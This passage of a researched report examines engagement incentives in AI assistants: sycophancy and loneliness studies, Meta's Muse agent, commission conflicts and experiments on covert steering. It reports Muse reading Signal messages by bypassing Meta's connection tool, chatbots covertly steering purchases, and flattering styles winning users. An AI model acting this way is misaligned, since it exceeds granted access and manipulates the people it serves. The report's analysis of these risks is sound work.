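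In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic style, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Offering a choice of personalities, as the DSA requires platforms to offer a choice of feeds, would therefore leave many people with a sycophantic assistant. Choosing a style is freer than accepting a default, but nobody had told the participants about the effect on their satisfaction with friends, so they did not explicitly consent to it.

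All of these experiments produced sycophancy by giving a model instructions. None trained a model on engagement and then followed its users, so linking a company's reward signal to a lasting change in people still requires combining separate studies.

### Loneliness and longer use

Some people benefit from a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each conversation. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions felt like attention, but on most days people who had just talked to the chatbot were less lonely than the controls.

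*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students with a well-being companion fared better than students without the app. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

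Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the passing of time could explain both changes.

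The expressive voice, the more engaging design, increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, from 4.4 with text. People given this voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness, whereas the simplest version of the carry-over argument predicts that they would do worse. These estimates compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, which is a weakness because the voice itself affected time spent. The advantage was also smaller among heavier users.

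People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to heavy use. Participants averaged about five minutes a day and the maximum was 28, so the trial can't show what happens to people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

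Surveys can reach regular users of companion chatbots but can't establish cause and effect. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but personality, social network size and problematic use did. Some users said they had gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of further isolation.

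*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, far longer than any of the trials. Those who kept up a companionship with a chatbot tended to have lower well-being later, which the researchers attributed to less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about why the others dropped out. Some participants may also have turned to the app because they were already losing touch with friends.

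The trials also leave out teenagers, the age group that worries regulators most. Fang and colleagues studied only adults, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite a survey in which 12 per cent of American teenagers said they turned to chatbots for personal support.

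## AI agents inside social products: what deployment shows so far

Meta also restricts its new AI agent, Muse, to adults, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). An AI agent answers questions and also acts for its user, such as by sending messages or buying things. Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026, as an app and as a contact in WhatsApp. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by late October. That is a large number for a new product but small compared with the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's other apps each day.

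Muse has been in use for three months, and so far there are company statements and news reports about it but no long trials. Most claims about how its incentives will affect people are therefore still inferences.

### What companies have deployed and who pays

Meta (2026) says its personal AI, Muse, can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate. It keeps working after people close the app, and it makes suggestions they haven't asked for, such as a shopping list based on a recipe video they saved on Instagram. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles. If users allow it, Muse can also analyse their bank data and health information (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?*).

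Muse carries no advertising. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that most people should be able to use it free, while heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Zuckerberg said he expects Meta to profit eventually "by taking a small fee from transactions" (Fried, *Meta's new motto*, 2026). In October he told investors that businesses would probably pay these fees. He also said that Meta would start making money from Muse sooner than it usually does with a new product, partly because of computing costs (Sunny, *Meta's Muse AI*).

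Meta says it does not share Muse conversations, or the data on the virtual computer it gives each user, with its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that only company policy prevents this sharing, at least until Meta releases a planned version that Meta itself can't see into. The promise does not cover training, and Meta may use the conversations to train its models unless users turn this off. Many shops also report their sales to Meta's advertising tools, and these reports might include purchases made by Muse, though this is an inference from how the tools normally work.

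Meta AI, the company's older assistant, has different rules. Roytburg (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with it to choose the adverts and recommendations in their feeds. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking boots may then see more posts about hiking. These conversations are revealing because people tell a chatbot things they would not write in a comment.

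Meta planned to tell users about the change by email and in its apps, and excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea for the time being, according to MacRumors (2025). Elsewhere, users could opt out only by no longer using Meta's AI products, as 9to5Mac noted. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects to target adverts. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, told The Record that Meta had found ways around broadly worded privacy promises before.

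A third set of rules covers Meta's Mac app for creators and small businesses. Meta can use what they share with the app to train AI and to target adverts, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). A person who uses all three products would have to remember which one they were talking to before deciding what to tell it.

Meta's Business Agent acts for sellers on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, where it answers customers' questions, recommends products from the seller's catalogue and closes sales. WhatsApp Business reports that more than one million businesses use it. Meta launched it worldwide in June 2026, free at first, and plans to charge businesses a subscription, according to Quartz (2026). PPC Land notes that the announcement gave no prices.

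Assistants on rival platforms began as chatbots that did little more than answer questions. Snapchat introduced My AI in 2023 and soon tested sponsored links in its replies. The company tells users that it may use their conversations to personalise adverts. TikTok tested a chatbot called Tako in the Philippines in 2023 to help people find videos. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, X's chatbot.

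### Muse's unbidden actions

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the company's AI agent, Muse, had done without being asked. Paul (2026) reports in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that one employee used Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing. Muse added the balances of two bank accounts to a message, though he had never discussed banking with it. Other employees received messages about childcare requests and product orders they had not made.

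Some feared that Muse was passing on other people's data. Meta said that the model had made up many of the messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to Muse. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can include message text. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test this. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. In both cases it bypassed the tool Meta provides for connecting apps.

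Two dozen posts can't show how common these problems are, and many came from a group where employees are supposed to report faults. Сизов (2026) reports in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* that Meta also told TechCrunch that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. The Signal test is stronger evidence because outsiders reproduced the access. But they asked Muse to read the messages, so the test doesn't show how often Muse would do so unprompted.

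None of this is evidence that Meta trained Muse to maximise engagement. A company with an incentive to increase engagement tends to keep behaviour that raises a measure it cares about. Seeing a stranger's bank balance in a chat about fishing frightens people and gives them a reason to delete the app, so it looks like a malfunction, whether Muse invented the figure or leaked it.

The Signal reminder is harder to classify. Muse accessed the message through a permission that Meta had chosen to switch on, and Meta advertises unprompted suggestions as a feature. A useful reminder also brings people back to the app. To find out whether engagement played a part, an outsider would need to see Meta's tests of how often Muse should send such messages and the measure Meta used to choose the frequency.

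### How an agent differs from a feed

| Point | Ranked feed | Agent such as Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Signal optimised | Predicted reactions, such as comments and viewing time | Not public. Meta reports accounts and daily returns, and expects fees on purchases |
| Time horizon | Mostly the next reaction or the current session | Tasks can run long after the app closes, but training may reward only short stretches (inference) |
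| Range of actions | Choosing and ordering posts | Writing, browsing, negotiating and buying |
| Knowledge of the user | Profile and engagement history | Also email, bank data and health information, if the user connects them |
| Noticing influence | Users see the posts but not why they came first | Users see a log of actions but may not see the options it rejected (inference) |
| Competition | Leaving means losing contact with friends | Friends matter less, but moving memories and permissions takes effort (inference) |

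The signal is the most important of these and the least known. A free conversation with Muse uses Meta's computing power and shows no adverts, so Meta has a financial reason to finish tasks quickly. Muse could reduce the time people spend on Facebook, because someone who asks it to find a second-hand bicycle doesn't have to scroll through listings. This is an inference from how Meta plans to make money, and nobody has published a test of it.

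Other evidence suggests that engagement still matters to Meta. Meta (2026) told investors that 60 per cent more people were using Meta AI each day since it rebuilt the assistant. According to Paul, it has also disclosed that about a quarter of people with Muse accounts return each day. OpenAI similarly said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it paid attention to how often people returned to ChatGPT, though it cared less about time spent than about whether they had done what they came for. Return visits can mean that an assistant is useful, or that people have got into the habit of asking it things they used to decide for themselves.

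A habit like that would correspond to the "hooked" state in the theory of preference shift. If people who rely on Muse buy more through it, making them more reliant would help a system maximise fees over a year. Meta has not disclosed how far ahead it looks when it trains and selects versions of Muse.

Competition may work in users' favour. Students stay on TikTok in large part because other students are there, whereas an agent that books flights is just as useful if none of your friends has one. However, Sunny reports that Zuckerberg has described a network in which people's agents buy things through businesses' agents. If most shops used Meta's Business Agent and it worked best with Muse, people would again have to stay because everyone else was there. Some banks and retailers already block agents, so access to sellers could become an important advantage.

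### What a commission could change

Muse would negotiate for the buyer, while Meta would supply the seller's agent and collect a fee from the seller when the two sides agreed. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, warns of a possible conflict of interest, because an agent that works well ends up mediating everything its user buys.

The conflict could arise in a hypothetical case where a woman's headphones have broken and she asks an agent what to do. The agent's company earns 2 per cent of any purchase, while her benefit from each option is what it is worth to her minus its price.

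| Option | Price | Value to her | Company's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the old pair at home | $0 | $55 | $0 |
| Buy a basic pair | $100 | $50 | $2 |
| Buy an expensive pair | $400 | $45 | $8 |

Suppose the agent scores each option like this, where λ is the weight on the company's income:

score = value to user + λ × fee

With λ at zero, the agent recommends the repair. Above 1.25, it recommends the expensive pair, which leaves her $10 worse off and earns the company $8. It never ranks the basic pair first. Every seller pays the same percentage, so no shop is paying extra for preference, but the fee still favours buying over repairing and expensive goods over cheap ones.

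A company wouldn't have to write λ into its code, because keeping whichever version of an agent earned the most per user could have the same effect. This wouldn't show up as engagement either. The woman might spend 30 seconds on the whole exchange, so a comparison of time spent would make the agent look better than any feed.

The incentive may also be weak. With a 2 per cent fee, Meta loses only $2 if Muse negotiates $100 off a price, and the user has a good reason to come back. Subscriptions reduce the conflict further, because subscribers can cancel. Advertising would pose a different problem. Advertisers can outbid their rivals for a recommendation, so the offer that earns Meta the most may have nothing to do with the price or the user's needs.

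### Experiments on steering and advertising

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can steer purchases, though not with Muse. *Experimental evidence that conversational AI can steer consumer behavior without detection* (Werner et al., 2024) found that a chatbot could significantly shift what people preferred to buy.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that, in some conditions, worked personalised product adverts into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the adverts and preferred answers with hidden ones. Asking people which answers they like would therefore not protect them from hidden adverts, just as it doesn't protect them from flattery.

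In a larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which the researchers had marked as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent when a search engine gave those books better positions. Random choice would have produced about 20 per cent, so better positions alone made little difference.

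Most participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and fewer than one in ten noticed when it had instructions to hide its aim. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. This study is the best evidence that an assistant can influence a purchase more than a ranked list can. But many people have no strong views about which e-book they want, and they might resist more when choosing insurance. The researchers also told the chatbot to persuade, which a company earning a small fee might never do.

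Companies can choose less intrusive designs. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and keep them separate from the answers, and said they would not influence what ChatGPT told people. In these experiments, by contrast, the adverts were part of the advice. Outsiders could check whether adverts influence ChatGPT's answers by asking the same questions with adverts on and off.

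Sellers can also influence agents. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, let AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the order, prices and labels of the products. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models bought it, and different models favoured different positions. The models tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, unlike the people in the e-book study, but a seller could still gain sales by rewriting a product description.

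In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering a better product. No company had trained them to do this for a commission. A bad purchase by Muse would therefore not prove that its fees had biased its choice. An audit would have to compare its choices with and without a fee at stake.

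### Consent to delegated action

Muse asks for more explicit consent than a feed, which shows people the next video without asking. Users choose which apps to connect, and can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. A separate system called Sentinel checks what Muse tries to do on the internet, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to Meta, Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a record of everything it has done.

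Asking users for permission more often doesn't always produce better consent. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. Muse therefore carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once a user has authorised them. That seems sensible, but it means Meta largely decides which actions are important enough to ask about.

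Defaults matter for the same reason. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The employee who got the Signal reminder did not recall granting one, and the testers found that Muse was using permissions from its initial setup in a way people might not expect. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications so that it can mention a delayed flight has not clearly agreed to let it read a sister's private messages, and the sister has not agreed at all.

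Unprompted messages raise a similar problem. A user who turns on suggestions agrees to receive them but can't know what they will be about or what will trigger them. A reminder about an unpaid bill and a suggestion to order Halloween costumes may arrive in the same friendly tone, even though the company would earn a fee only on the costumes.

A user can approve an agent's task without consenting to the influence that comes with it. In the invented example, the woman might see a request to buy the $400 headphones, with the correct price, and tap "approve". She would be consenting to the purchase, but not to the agent leaving out the repair because it earned no fee. She could not discover that omission from a record of completed actions. For her consent to cover the influence as well, she would have to know about the fee and see the best option that paid none.

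Under traditional law, a human agent who buys something for a client generally must put the client's interests first and may not take a secret commission. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* warns that the word "agent" may make people think an AI system has such a duty, when it doesn't. Meta's terms also make users responsible for what Muse does, according to Paul. Users therefore carry much of the risk of hiring an agent without one of the main protections. Disclosing fees would help, but the e-book study suggests that a label alone may not change what people choose.

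### Commitments, lawsuits and laws

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in writing down whose interests its models should serve. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to what people intend the foundation, and adds harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. Steering someone towards a worse product for a commission would be hard to reconcile with those values.

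The Model Spec describes intended behaviour but does not disclose the rewards used in training. OpenAI already opposed flattery when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, which it had to withdraw. A published standard still helps outsiders, because they can compare the product with it and hold the company to it.

On 14 October, two weeks before the new version, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suit probably did not cause the revision, since OpenAI had published its first Model Spec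 in May 2024 and a reorganisation on this scale takes time.

Other safeguards followed pressure more closely:

| Date | Pressure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide | The company announces new protections for minors within about a day |
| August 2025 | Press reports about users with delusions | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break |
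| August 2025 | Parents sue OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide | OpenAI introduces parental controls a month later |
| October 2025 | More lawsuits, and a California law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| September 2026 | Meta's settlement over teenagers, and years of privacy complaints | Muse launches for adults only, with conversations kept from advertising systems |

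In some cases, the pressure achieved less than the order of events suggests. Character.AI is unlikely to have designed its protections in a day, so the lawsuit may only have hurried the announcement. Safeguards that companies introduced without a scandal also attract less attention, as with changes to feeds. But companies introduced the main protections for teenagers after deaths and lawsuits, having known from the start that teenagers used their products.

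Outside pressure does not always change a platform's practices. EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to suspend Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising, arguing that the conversations can reveal mental health problems and other intimate matters. Almost a year after Meta announced this use, Fried noted that some of the privacy protections for Muse did not extend to people using Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

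The new laws also don't regulate what companion chatbots are optimised for. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably covers most uses of Meta's Business Agent.

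Muse is the best case for the view that companies will protect users without being forced to, because Meta built in its main limits before Muse had harmed anyone. Meta had a commercial reason to do this, since few people will give their email and bank data to a company they distrust. Zuckerberg argues against industry-wide safety standards on the grounds that companies already have an incentive to earn trust and avoid lawsuits. The incentive is real, but Meta still shipped Muse with access to Android notifications switched on. Apple gave people more control over agents only after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on a Mac.

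Trust also protects users from some failures better than others. A user who receives a stranger's bank balance will complain, and may leave. Most people in the e-book experiment never noticed that a chatbot was steering them, so a company that did the same would lose little trust until somebody else found out.
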